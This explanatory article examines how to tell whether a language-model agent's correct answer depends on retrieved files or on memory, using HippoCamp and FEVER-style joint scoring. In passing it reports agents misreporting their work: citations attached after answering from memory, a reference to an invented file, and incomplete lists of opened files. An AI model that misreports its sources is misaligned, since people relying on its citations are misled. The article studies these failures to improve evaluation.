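# Correct answers without supporting evidence: how to tell when a language-model agent answers from memory

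## What it means for an agent's answer to rest on evidence

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using billions of numerical weights learned from a very large body of text. Those weights store many facts, which the model can state without looking anything up. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge, because "parameter" is another word for a weight, and the everyday name is memory. An agent is a language model that takes steps before it answers, such as searching, opening files or running code.

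People give agents files and search tools largely because a model's memory has known limits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three: a model can produce confident falsehoods when a question goes beyond what it reliably learned, its training data stop at some date, and it lacks deep knowledge of a company's internal documents. An answer is grounded if it depends on the evidence supplied in that run. Marking an answer right or wrong cannot show whether it is grounded, because an agent with files can still reach a right answer from memory, and that answer looks just like one that came from the files.

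*HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides the example used throughout. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers used to compare systems, built from three simulated personal computers holding more than 2,000 files. One computer belongs to a fictional financial analyst, who asks what drove Walmart's revenue growth from the third quarter of fiscal 2025 to the second quarter of fiscal 2026, roughly August 2024 to July 2025. The analyst's disk contains the quarterly filings and earnings-call transcripts. Management attributed growth in the first three quarters to more transactions and more units sold, and in the last quarter to more transactions and larger average purchases.

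Suppose an assistant receives this question as a line of text with no file contents attached. In the part of HippoCamp that gives agents a command line, the assistant has five commands. One lists files, one returns a file's metadata (such as its type and dates), and the other three return the file as text, as an image or in its original form. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes another command or its final answer. The full record of these steps and results is called the trajectory.

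Nothing in this loop requires the assistant to open a filing, and models differ in how readily they look things up. In experiments with *MERMAID* (2026), a fact-checking system, the OSS family of models relied heavily on memory and seldom called a tool, while GPT and Qwen models used tools more selectively and gathered better evidence.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) takes the choice away. A search program picks passages and puts them into the model's input before the model writes anything. Even then memory stays in play, and the standard formula makes it easy to see why. Write $P(a \mid q)$ for the probability that the model, working from memory, gives answer $a$ to question $q$. With retrieved documents $d$, *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives the probability as

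$$\sum_{d} P(a \mid q, d)\, P_{\text{ret}}(d \mid q),$$

where $P_{\text{ret}}$ is the chance that the search program picks document $d$. The same weights produce the first factor. If the documents make no difference to the model, then $P(a \mid q, d)$ equals $P(a \mid q)$ for every $d$, the retrieval probabilities add up to one, and the whole sum collapses back to $P(a \mid q)$. The search ran, and the answer is exactly what memory would have produced.

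### Routes to a correct answer

The assistant can get the Walmart question right in at least six ways.

1. It reads the gold evidence, meaning the files that the benchmark's annotators marked as supporting the correct answer. Here those are filings and call transcripts from the quarters in question.
2. It reads other files that support the answer just as well, such as a colleague's note repeating management's explanation. Yang and colleagues recorded only the smallest set of files sufficient for each answer, and they accept that an agent may find a different valid path.
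3. It recalls the answer. Newspapers cover Walmart's earnings, so a model whose training data run past the summer of 2025 may well have the explanation in its weights. How much models recall varies a great deal. For *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), researchers put 3,869 benchmark questions to two models with no retrieval at all. DeepSeek matched the reference answer exactly on 36.65% of them and Qwen3-32B on 18.58%.
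4. It eliminates the alternatives. This needs a list of options, say more transactions, an acquisition or a currency gain, of which the assistant can rule out all but one.
5. It guesses and gets lucky.
6. It finds a leaked copy of the answer key.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, deleted the gene PECAM1 from a dataset, then asked an agent which gene in that dataset identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but still chose it by elimination, as "the only option left", and the answer received full marks on the benchmark. Memory probably helped too, since PECAM1 is a textbook marker for these cells.

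Lucky guesses are also hard to distinguish from recalled answers. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents. As a check on the benchmark, the researchers had six leading models guess the answers from the questions alone. The models got between 9.1% and 15.2% right, with an average of 11.2%. The researchers attributed about 3 points of that average to chance on yes/no and other two-way questions, and the remaining 8 to memory. This split is rough, because a model can also remember the answer to a yes/no question.

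The assistant may get different parts of one answer in different ways. For example, it could recall the first three Walmart quarters from memory and need the disk only for the last, where the explanation changed.

### Access, support and dependence

To sort these cases, it helps to check three things about an answer and a particular file. Access is whether the agent opened the file. Support is whether the file's content backs the answer. Dependence is whether the answer would have changed if the file's content or name had been different.

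*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a faithful citation by nearly the same three conditions: the system must have retrieved the cited document, the document must support the statement, and the document must have had a causal effect on the statement. RAG systems meet the retrieval condition almost automatically, but an agent that chooses its own files may not.

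Take just one part of the Walmart answer, that more transactions drove growth in the early quarters. The assistant can write that sentence under very different conditions:

| What the assistant does | Access | Support | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens Walmart's 2017 annual report, which is too old to help, and answers from memory | yes | no | no |
| Opens nothing and answers from memory, while an unread call transcript on the disk contains the same explanation | no | yes | no |
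| Sees a slide deck named "record store traffic" in the file list, infers the answer from the name and leaves the deck closed; the slides do not discuss revenue | no | no | yes |
| Opens the transcript and repeats its explanation, but would have written the same had management credited higher prices | yes | yes | no |
| Opens the transcript and would have followed it either way | yes | yes | yes |

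The last row is the grounded answer. The top three are unsupported correct answers, meaning the assistant was right but had not obtained evidence for what it wrote. The remaining row is harder to classify because the assistant opened the right file and the file backs the answer, but the answer still came from memory.

Something like the file-name case has happened in practice. Zhang and Li edited data files to see whether agents would follow the change, and during development one agent recovered an edit from a file name stored in the header of a compressed file. In a milder version, the agent does open the file. Wallat and colleagues describe a citation to a document that shaped the answer but does not contain the statement, so the agent accessed the document and depended on it, but the document does not support the statement.

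Access, support and dependence each need a different test. To check access, researchers can read the trajectory, which at least shows which files the tools returned. To check support, a person or a program has to compare the cited file with the answer. Researchers usually automate this with a model that judges whether a passage implies a statement. To check dependence, researchers have to change or remove the evidence, run the agent again and compare the answers.

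Reading one run carefully is no substitute for an intervention. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a system answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that sentence. The system could produce this same output by taking the answer from the document, or by answering from memory and then attaching a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization.

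Zhang and Li turn this into a short proof. For any trajectory and the answer it led to, there could be two agents that both produce them from the original files and differ only in what they would do with altered files. If the Walmart transcript had credited higher prices, for example, one would have changed its answer and the other would not. A grader that works only from the original run receives the same input from both agents and has to give them the same mark, so no such grader, human or machine, can certify dependence.

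The proof does not establish how often models answer from memory when they have retrieved passages. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured this in six small open models by replacing a fact in the passages with a false one and asking the question again. A model that still gave the original value must have taken it from memory, because the passages no longer contained it. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be classified, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these remembered claims still carried a citation, about the same share as among claims that followed the passages. A standard support checker distinguished remembered claims from those that followed the passages no better than chance.

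These rates depend on how strange the false fact is. A Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the planted date was two to five years off and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. Any figure for how much a model relies on memory therefore applies only to a given kind of conflict.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) copied four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that claim, then ran the model again. On two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, the citation moved to the altered passage about one time in seven, although the passage that supported the claim was still available to the model. The model had 7 billion parameters, so the rate may not carry over to the strongest agents. The result is still enough to rule out treating a citation as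 a record of where an answer came from.

### Answer accuracy and evidence F1

Benchmarks that supply files usually report two kinds of number. One is answer accuracy, the share of questions whose final answer a grader judges correct. In HippoCamp the grader is a language model, GPT-4o, which is given the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, but not the gold files, so all six routes earn the same credit.

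The evidence scores compare the agent's files with the gold files. Write $G$ for the set of gold files for a question and $R$ for the agent's files. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Evidence precision is the share of the agent's files that are gold, and evidence recall is the share of the gold files that the agent found. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the smaller of the two.

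Suppose a simpler version of the Walmart question has two gold files, a call transcript and a quarterly filing. The assistant opens four files: the transcript, the 2017 annual report, a slide deck and a colleague's note. Only the transcript is gold, so precision is 1/4, or 0.25. The assistant found one of the two gold files, so recall is 1/2, or 0.5. F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 / (0.25 + 0.5), or about 0.33.

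The score of 0.33 would stay the same if the colleague's note contained the complete explanation, because the annotators did not mark the note as gold. An assistant that opened exactly the two gold files and then answered from memory would score a perfect 1. F1 measures how closely the files an agent opened match the gold list, so it doesn't show whether the answer depended on them. This matters because Yang and colleagues infer that an agent was relying on memory when its accuracy is well above its F1.

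Yang and colleagues compute F1 for each question and then average, so the reported F1 is not the harmonic mean of the reported precision and recall. Their plain RAG system averaged 21.7% precision and 69.3% recall, whose harmonic mean is about 33%, but its reported F1 is 27.1%. Benchmarks also differ in which files they count as the agent's. HippoCamp counts files that the system retrieved or referred to, while the PDF benchmark counts the pages that the agent cited. An agent scored on its citations can get credit for citing a page it never opened.

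Answering from memory is not in itself a fault. An assistant that remembers the real figures can notice that a file is corrupted, and a model that keeps the true date when a passage gives one more than a century off is arguably doing the right thing. Zhang and Li's measure of grounding does not penalize prior knowledge as long as the answer still responds to the evidence. Wallat and colleagues ask only that a system answering from memory cite itself or leave the citation out. The harm comes when an analyst relies on a sentence marked "according to the second-quarter call" that the assistant never checked against the call, or when a buyer takes a high score on a file-reading benchmark as proof that the agent reads the files.

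## Reading a gap between answer accuracy and evidence F1

HippoCamp, which Yang and colleagues published in April 2026, has 581 questions about the files of three fictional people. Bei is a student who also makes videos, Adam is a legal executive, and Victoria is the financial analyst who asks about Walmart. The published percentages are consistent with 521 factual questions, such as which class a set of lecture notes comes from, and 60 "profiling" questions about habits and preferences, whose answers a system usually has to piece together from many files. Each system worked on one person's files at a time.

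### From a gap to a claim about memory

One of the systems gives OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the five file commands and lets it work through the disk step by step. On factual questions, it reached 48.2% accuracy but an evidence F1 of only 24.6%. Yang and colleagues infer from this gap that the agent relied on memory, and they read its profiling results (30.0% accuracy, 11.1% F1) the same way.

The argument holds only if the agent answered correctly on questions where it lacked the gold files, and did so from memory. Two averages over hundreds of questions are weak evidence for either condition.

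Yang and colleagues also found cases where evidence F1 was higher than answer accuracy. One involved ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and issuing a search. With the open model Qwen3, ReAct scored 43.1% evidence F1 on factual questions but only 28.5% accuracy. They conclude that this system finds relevant files but fails to turn them into correct answers.

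In one reported example of poor grounding, a GPT-5.2 agent was asked what the user does each week for their health. The answer was in calendar entries, running logs, photos, voice memos, notes and emails. The agent instead named a file called Health_Journal_2024_Q4.txt, which did not exist, and then reported that it could not open it. This is a serious failure, but it is weak evidence of answering from memory, because the user is fictional and no training text contains their weekly routine. At most, the model knows what people in general do for their health. If the scoring program counts invented files as part of the agent's evidence list, they also lower the list's precision.

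Yang and colleagues also cite as support a breakdown of the scores by the skills each question needs. They report that on profiling questions the GPT-5.2 agent got 44.1% right where the question called for reasoning but only 27.3% where it called for interpreting file contents, and they suggest that memory may explain the gap. However, the breakdown's profiling and factual labels look swapped. Search-R1, a model trained to issue searches while it writes, has an F1 of 34.2% under profiling and 10.1% under factual, while the main results give it 10.8% on profiling questions and 41.0% on factual ones. All nine systems show the same reversal, so the 44.1% and 27.3% probably describe factual questions. Whichever label is right, the two figures come from different sets of questions, so a difference in difficulty could also explain the gap.

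### How surplus files lower F1

The appendix to HippoCamp gives precision and recall separately, which makes it possible to see where a low F1 comes from. These are the results on factual questions for five of the nine systems, in percent, with the difference between accuracy and recall added:

| System | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy minus recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 27.6 | 28.1 | 21.8 | 75.0 | −47.4 |
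| ReAct with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1 | 24.8 | 18.9 | 80.8 | −45.7 |
| ReAct with Qwen3 | 26.7 | 39.7 | 37.3 | 54.6 | −27.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with file commands | 45.7 | 22.9 | 18.0 | 47.6 | −1.9 |
| ChatGPT Agent Mode | 56.8 | 30.9 | 33.9 | 30.3 | +26.5 |

The GPT-5.2 agent's accuracy is 45.7% in the appendix and 48.2% in the main results, although both figures describe the same answers. The main results average the accuracies for the three computers (29.8% for Bei, 59.2% for Adam and 55.7% for Victoria), while the appendix averages over questions. The percentages are consistent with 215 factual questions about Bei's files, 103 about Adam's and 203 about Victoria's, which would give a mean of 45.7%. Bei's computer was the hardest of the three and had about 41% of the factual questions, so counting every question equally lowers the accuracy. F1 falls from 24.6% to 22.9% for the same reason.

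Both versions are valid, but comparing accuracy from one with recall from the other is a mistake because they weight the questions differently. The rest of this section uses the averages over questions for all calculations that involve recall.

The GPT-5.2 agent's recall of 47.6% is more than double its F1. It found nearly half of the gold files on average, along with many others. To see what the extra files do, take a question with one gold file and an agent that opens five files, the gold one among them. Precision is 1/5 and recall is 1, so

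$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 1}{0.2 + 1} \approx 0.33.$$

Suppose the agent finds the answer in the gold file and gets the question right. If it did this on every question, its accuracy would be 100% and its F1 33%, a gap of 67 points even though every answer was fully supported. A careful person searching an unfamiliar disk would also open a few files to find the right one.

In the GPT-5.2 agent's case, surplus files can account for the entire gap. If every non-gold file were removed from the agent's list, precision would be 1 on each question where it had found any gold files, and F1 on a question with recall $r$ would be $2r/(1+r)$. This is never smaller than $r$, so the average F1 would be at least the average recall of 47.6%, which is slightly above the agent's accuracy. The gap would disappear even though the gold files the agent found, its answers and the knowledge in its weights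 were unchanged.

ChatGPT Agent Mode, OpenAI's hosted agent product, would by contrast still have a gap of at least 10 points after the surplus files were removed. Its average recall is 30.3%, so the same calculation puts its F1 at no more than about 46.5%, while its accuracy is 56.8%. (This is an upper limit because the curve $2r/(1+r)$ is concave, so the average of its values cannot exceed its value at the average recall.)

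ReAct with Gemini shows that the raw gap can be misleading. In the main results, its accuracy on factual questions is 38.7% and its F1 is 26.5%. The rule that Yang and colleagues apply to GPT-5.2 would suggest that it too relies on memory. Yet its recall is 80.8%, the highest of all nine systems. Its F1 is low because its evidence included a great deal of other material along with most of the gold evidence.

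A gap near zero is no more informative. Standard RAG scores 30.2% accuracy and 30.0% F1 in the main results, but these similar scores don't show that its answers track its evidence, since it found three quarters of the gold files and still got most questions wrong. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, while F1 measures the overlap between two lists, so there is no reason to expect the two percentages to match in a well-grounded system.

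### A lower bound from recall

Recall makes it possible to prove something about the first step of the argument, that the agent was right on questions where it lacked gold files. For each question $i$, let $c_i$ be 1 if the judge marked the answer correct and 0 if not. Let $r_i$ be the evidence recall, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the agent missed at least one gold file and 0 if it had them all. Then for every question

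$$c_i - r_i \le c_i m_i.$$

There are only two cases to check. If the agent had every gold file, $r_i$ is 1, so the left side is 0 or −1 and the right side is 0. If it missed a file, the right side is $c_i$, and the left side is $c_i$ minus a number that is zero or more. Averaging over all the questions gives

$$\text{share answered correctly with gold files missing} \;\ge\; \text{accuracy} - \text{mean recall}.$$

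For the GPT-5.2 agent on factual questions, the right side is 45.7 − 47.6, or −1.9 points. A share can't be negative anyway, so this bound adds no information. The published averages are compatible with the agent having had every gold file for every question it answered correctly. That would be surprising, and some of its correct answers probably did lack gold evidence. But the averages don't establish this, and the claim that the agent answers from memory depends on it.

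The bound is informative for ChatGPT Agent Mode. Its accuracy of 56.8% minus its recall of 30.3% leaves 26.5 points, so on at least about 138 of the 521 factual questions, the judge accepted the answer although the agent's recorded files did not include all the gold ones. Yang and colleagues present this system as a success because it repeatedly lists folders, reads candidate files and revises its guesses. They suspect the GPT-5.2 agent of answering from memory, but its averages on factual questions do not prove anything similar.

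On profiling questions, the lower bound is positive for both agents. The GPT-5.2 agent had 30.0% accuracy and 8.3% recall, a difference of 21.7 points, or at least 13 of the 60 questions. ChatGPT Agent Mode had 48.3% accuracy and 15.8% recall, a difference of 32.5 points.

F1 cannot replace recall in the inequality, even though benchmarks report F1 in their headline tables. The proof relies on recall being 1 whenever the agent has all the gold files, but F1 can be 0.33 in that situation, as in the example with five files. Accuracy minus F1 gives a lower bound on the share of correct answers for which the agent's list differed from the gold list in any way, including by having one extra file. For the GPT-5.2 agent, that share is at least 22.8 points, but this result is of little interest.

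F1 minus accuracy, by contrast, is a valid lower bound on the share of questions where the agent had some gold evidence and still answered wrongly, because F1 on a question is above zero only if the agent found at least one gold file. For ReAct with Qwen3, this bound is 39.7 − 26.7, or 13 points. Using recall instead of F1 gives a stronger bound of 27.9 points. Yang and colleagues offer a reading for each direction of the gap, but only one is guaranteed. When F1 exceeds accuracy, the agent must have failed on some questions for which it had relevant files, but accuracy above F1 doesn't establish that it answered some questions correctly without them.

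Even a large positive bound does not determine how many correct answers an agent gave without finding any gold file. Suppose two agents answer the same 100 questions, each with two gold files, and both score 60% accuracy and 30% mean recall. The first agent finds one gold file on each of 60 questions and answers only those questions correctly. The second finds both gold files on 30 questions, gets all of those wrong, and answers 60 of the remaining 70 correctly without finding any gold file. The bound is 30 points for both agents, but the number of correct answers given without any gold file is zero for the first and 60 for the second.

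The bound can also miss unsupported answers. HippoCamp computes its headline scores over whole files, so an agent that opens the right 200-page PDF at the wrong page gets full recall. Yang and colleagues recorded the pages and timestamps that hold the evidence, but they use them mainly to diagnose errors. The bound covers only whether the agent opened the files on one particular list, not whether its answer depended on them.

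### Why correct answers can lack gold files

Suppose that the first step holds, as it does for ChatGPT Agent Mode. Memory is then one candidate among several.

The agent may have found the answer in a file that isn't on the gold list. HippoCamp's design makes this likely. When choosing whose files to use, Yang and colleagues required at least two independent pieces of evidence for key personal facts, so that annotators could check one against the other. Because the gold list is minimal, it may include only one of them. If a dentist's appointment is in both a calendar entry and an email, and the annotator listed only the calendar entry, an agent that reads only the email gets the answer right with zero recall. Yang and colleagues also write that a successful solution must recover the essential evidence on the gold list. That is true only when no other file contains the same information, which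 is often not the case on a personal computer full of attachments and old versions.

Agents can even create the other source themselves. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that require running PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry and writes its results to a long report. In one set-up, the agent received the report's table of contents and had to open the parts it wanted. GPT-5.4 opened no part of the report in 42% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53% and GPT-5.2 in 60%.

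These agents were mostly reading a file other than the report, so treating the report as the gold file would make them seem to answer without evidence. An agent can tell the simulator to write chosen quantities to a second file, and the GPT models usually did so and answered from that. Zhang and colleagues re-ran all 11,007 simulator calls and could establish for each run which values the agent had computed and which it had seen. In a version of the test without answer options, GPT-5.4 saw no part of the report on 97 of 145 questions, but it had read a file of its own on all 97.

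The switch of files led to some wrong answers. The agents' own files gave the same values with more digits, and the GPT models tended to cut digits off instead of rounding. On one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 chose 2.750, which was wrong. When Zhang and colleagues held the simulation fixed and changed only how the report reached the agent, GPT-5.2 lost 9.4 points of accuracy with the table of contents. An instruction naming the report as the authoritative source cut the share of unopened reports to below 2%. An agent's choice between two valid sources can therefore affect its accuracy a good deal, even though neither choice involves answering from memory.

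A second benchmark, *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), makes it easier to study correct answers without gold evidence, because its conversations are invented and there is little for a model to have memorised. It contains generated workplace chats from four industries, with 30,000 messages in each. Yang, Lai and colleagues tested systems that store such chats and answer questions about them later, and compared each system's accuracy with its recall of the gold messages. The two were close for most systems, but Hindsight, which rewrites messages into consolidated notes, had higher accuracy than recall on the finance chats. The researchers attribute results of this kind mainly to systems combining other stored messages.

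GPT-5 both wrote the chats in GroupMemBench and answered the questions, so it might guess well what a colleague it had invented would have decided. This is less likely because the team kept a question only if a baseline search system had failed on it. GroupMemBench still shows that accuracy can exceed recall where memorised facts are an unlikely explanation.

Another possibility is that the agent opened gold files that are missing from the record. HippoCamp's evaluation software can log every request from agents that use file commands, because it sits between the model and the disk. ChatGPT Agent Mode, however, runs on OpenAI's own platform, with tools that the evaluators do not control. Yang and colleagues report that it often left out file references and that they then had to rerun it. If it read six files and named two, its recorded recall would be too low, and the 26.5 points would partly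 reflect how fully it reports its sources. Its precision was 33.9%, against 18.0% for the GPT-5.2 agent. Listing only the files it found useful could explain the higher precision, but so could a better search.

This explanation is hard to dismiss for ChatGPT Agent Mode, the only system with a positive bound on factual questions. Without a log of what it opened, nobody can tell how much of the difference is real.

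The judge could also be too lenient. GPT-4o is instructed to accept paraphrases and extra details that do not conflict with the reference answer. Yang and colleagues had people check a sample of its verdicts, including cases where it might accept unsupported elaboration, but they don't report the rate of agreement. Leniency would inflate accuracy without changing recall, which would raise the bound. For leniency alone to explain the ChatGPT Agent Mode result, about 138 of the 296 answers that the judge accepted would have to be wrong, an error rate that would make the benchmark useless for other purposes too. Leniency is a more plausible explanation for a gap of a few points.

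Models may answer some questions correctly by guessing or from general knowledge. In the PHREEQC study, models without the simulator answered 26% to 46% of the four-option questions correctly, although the wrong options usually differed from the right one only in the last digit. When an agent with the simulator answered correctly without seeing the right value, Zhang and colleagues attributed this to guessing or to picking the nearest option.

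HippoCamp's questions are open-ended, which makes blind guessing harder, but some lend themselves to generic advice. One asks how to get started on the guitar, and another asks how to arrange folders for study materials on reinforcement learning. The gold answers draw on the user's own files, in five or six different formats, but a sensible general answer might overlap with the gold answers enough for the judge to accept it. Another question asks how Apple's share buybacks might change if its cash balances fell or interest rates moved, and a model trained on financial news can say a lot about that. Yang and colleagues accepted a question only if the files supported its answer and a glance at file names was not enough to answer it, but they did not require that a model without the files fail.

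General knowledge of this kind is stored in the weights, so in a broad sense it is parametric knowledge. But using it differs in practice from recalling a specific fact that someone could check, such as Walmart's actual explanation for its growth. A model that correctly guesses that a busy professional goes running is relying on a stereotype that happened to fit.

Finally, an agent may need only part of the evidence to answer correctly. The evidence for the Walmart question includes both call transcripts and quarterly filings, but an agent might get the full explanation from the transcripts alone. The most extreme case is a question about how long Bei's last stay in Japan was, which has 111 gold files. An agent that found only the outbound and return tickets, if they are on the disk, would have a supported answer but a recall of about 2%. Another question, about companies incorporated after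 2015, has 56 gold files. The evidence for profiling questions is usually spread over many files, so correct answers with low recall may be quite common. The 21.7-point bound for the GPT-5.2 agent is therefore weaker evidence of anything suspicious.

When the gold list has only one file, the agent either had that file or did not, so partial evidence cannot explain the gap. This is the case for 354 of HippoCamp's 581 questions. Accuracy and recall on these questions alone would be far more informative than the overall averages, but Yang and colleagues do not report them separately.

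### Private files and public documents

If memory produces the gap, it should be larger where the files contain public material and smaller where they contain private material. HippoCamp allows a rough comparison. Bei's computer holds coursework, travel plans, chats, photos and videos. For Adam and Victoria, whose real counterparts could not share confidential work files, Yang and colleagues added documents from two public collections. One is FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, and the other is LegalBench-RAG, a set about legal texts. They rewrote the legal documents to remove real names. The financial ones are easier to recognise, as Victoria's Walmart question shows. These are the results on factual questions, in percent:

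| Computer | GPT-5.2 accuracy | GPT-5.2 F1 | Gap | ChatGPT Agent Mode accuracy | ChatGPT Agent Mode F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bei (student) | 29.8 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Adam (law) | 59.2 | 31.6 | 27.6 | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.1 |
| Victoria (finance) | 55.7 | 29.0 | 26.7 | 67.0 | 29.3 | 37.7 |

For both systems, the gap is larger on the two computers with public documents. ReAct with Gemini shows the same pattern. Its gap is nearly 20 points on each of those computers, while on Bei's its F1 is slightly higher than its accuracy. This pattern is the best evidence in HippoCamp that the systems answer partly from memory.

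A larger gap on Adam's and Victoria's computers than on Bei's isn't strong evidence that the agent answers from memory, because the computers differ in other ways. Documents make up about 80% of the files on Adam's and Victoria's computers but only 27% on Bei's, where most files are images, video and audio. A model that reads text better than it watches videos would have higher accuracy on the first two even without using memory. The result also depends on whether one measures the gap by subtracting F1 from accuracy or by dividing accuracy by F1. Division makes the gap largest on the private files of Bei, the student, where the GPT-5.2 agent's accuracy is 2.3 times its F1, compared with 1.9 times for Adam and for Victoria.

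Most of the 16.8-point gap for Bei probably comes from something other than recalled facts. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, four months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions and answers in training, and it can hardly have memorised what is in a fictional student's notes or photos. General knowledge could still help with part of a task. One question asks which photo on the disk meets the requirements for a Japanese visa, and a model may know the requirements without opening the official document, which is one of the gold files. It would still have to look at the photos. Surplus files are the most obvious explanation for the gap, but this is a guess because the published results do not include precision and recall for each computer.

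A closed-book run, in which the same model gets the same questions but no files, would measure more directly what memory can contribute. Yang and colleagues don't report one. Every system they compared had access to the disk, so their results don't show how many of its correct answers the GPT-5.2 agent could have given without it. Their suggestion about parametric knowledge may well be right for a good number of questions, particularly Victoria's, but we can't tell how many from the gap between accuracy and F1.

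### A procedure for reading a gap

Someone who meets such a gap in a benchmark's results can get further with a few checks, roughly in order of effort.

1. Make sure that accuracy and the evidence scores cover the same questions with the same weights. If one is an average over groups and the other an average over questions, recompute one of them.
2. Set F1 aside and subtract mean recall from accuracy. If the result is zero or negative, the averages do not show that any correct answer lacked gold evidence. If it is positive, it is the smallest possible share of questions that the agent answered correctly with gold files missing.
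3. Find out where the agent's file list came from. A log of every file the tools returned is much better than the files the agent chose to mention, and a system that reports its sources patchily will look as if it had answered without them.
4. Look at questions with exactly one gold file, and count the correct answers for which the agent never opened it. This removes partial evidence as an explanation.
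5. Read a sample of those answers together with the other files the agent opened. Some of these files will contain the answer, and some of the answers will turn out to be vague enough that the judge should have rejected them.
6. Compare questions about private or invented material with questions about public material of the same format and difficulty. If the cases that survive the earlier checks cluster in the public material, memory becomes a serious candidate, and a closed-book run is worth its cost.

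## Scoring each answer together with its evidence

Two averages can't show whether an agent had the evidence on the questions it got right, because averaging discards the pairing. The simplest repair is to keep it: for each question, record whether the answer was correct and whether the agent had complete evidence, then count the four combinations. Suppose two agents answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 right and has complete evidence for 45:

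| Answer and evidence | Likely reading | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, evidence complete | The agent had what it needed | 45 | 5 |
| Correct, evidence incomplete | Memory, a guess, or evidence missing from the gold list | 15 | 55 |
| Wrong, evidence complete | The agent found the evidence and failed to use it | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong, evidence incomplete | The search failed | 40 | 0 |

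Agent A is right whenever it has complete evidence, so a better search would probably help it. Agent B is wrong on 40 of the 45 questions for which it had complete evidence, and right on all 55 others. The two agents would have identical results in a benchmark that published only averages.

The joint score is the share of questions in the top row. With accuracy $A$ and a share $E$ of questions with complete evidence, it can lie anywhere in the range

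$$\max(0,\; A + E - 1) \;\le\; \text{joint score} \;\le\; \min(A, E).$$

In this example, the joint score must be between 5% and 45%. It can't exceed 45% because only 45 of the 100 questions have complete evidence. It can't fall below 5% because 60 correct answers and 45 questions with complete evidence add up to 105, so at least five questions must have both. Even Agent A gave 15 correct answers with incomplete evidence, the minimum guaranteed by the earlier bound from averages. Multiplying the averages gives 27%, but that is right only if correctness and evidence are unrelated, and they should be related in an agent that reads its files.

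### FEVER, HotpotQA and KILT

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which predates today's agents, scores answers and evidence jointly. It contains 185,445 short claims made by rewriting sentences from Wikipedia. A system labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and returns the sentences that justify the label. A "supported" or "refuted" label counts only if the system also returns at least one complete set of evidence sentences. The baseline system labelled 50.91% of the test claims correctly, but only 31.87% when the evidence also had to be right. For about 19% of the claims, it gave the correct label without complete evidence.

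Memory is only one possible explanation for those 19 points. Guessing among three labels succeeds a third of the time, and the gold evidence was incomplete. Thorne and colleagues checked 961 failed predictions by hand and found that in 210 of them the system had retrieved valid evidence that the annotators had missed.

The rule also has a loophole, because claims labelled as lacking enough information need no evidence. These claims made up a third of the test set, so a program that gave every claim this label would score 33.3%, slightly more than the baseline, without retrieving any evidence.

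A competition on the same task drew 23 teams. Two of them show how far a joint score and evidence F1 can diverge (all figures in percent):

| Team | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Evidence F1 | Label accuracy | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCL Machine Reading Group | 22.16 | 82.84 | 34.97 | 67.62 | 62.52 |
| Papelo | 92.18 | 50.02 | 64.85 | 61.08 | 57.36 |

*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that UCL's label accuracy was nearly 33 points higher than its evidence F1. The F1 was low because UCL's system returned many surplus sentences. Answering from memory can't explain most of the gap, because the joint score shows that only about 5% of claims had a correct label but incomplete evidence.

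*HotpotQA* (2018), a set of about 113,000 questions that mostly require facts from two Wikipedia articles, introduced a joint score with partial credit. It measures how well the words of the answer match the reference answer, giving a precision and a recall, and does the same for the supporting sentences. Write $p_a$ and $r_a$ for the answer's precision and recall, and $p_s$ and $r_s$ for those of the sentences. For each question, the joint score is the harmonic mean of the two products $p_a p_s$ and $r_a r_s$:

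$$\text{joint } F_1 = \frac{2\, p_a p_s r_a r_s}{p_a p_s + r_a r_s}.$$

In the version that required searching all of Wikipedia, the baseline had an F1 of 34.40% for answers and 40.69% for supporting sentences, and a joint F1 of 17.85%.

A stricter variant, joint exact match, gives credit only if the answer and the list of sentences both match the reference exactly. The published figures imply that the baseline got both right on 2.63% of questions, only the answer on 22.60%, only the sentences on 2.44%, and neither on 72.33%. Exact match is a harsh standard, and even human annotators reached only 52.30% on it in a separate sample of 1,000 questions.

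*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) brings eleven datasets together on one copy of Wikipedia and scores each answer jointly with its evidence. A system earns points for an answer only if it ranks a complete set of supporting pages at the top, so if the set has two pages, they must be the first two. Under this rule, a RAG system's score fell from 44.39% to 32.69% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, and from 26.97% to 3.21% on HotpotQA, where every question needs two pages.

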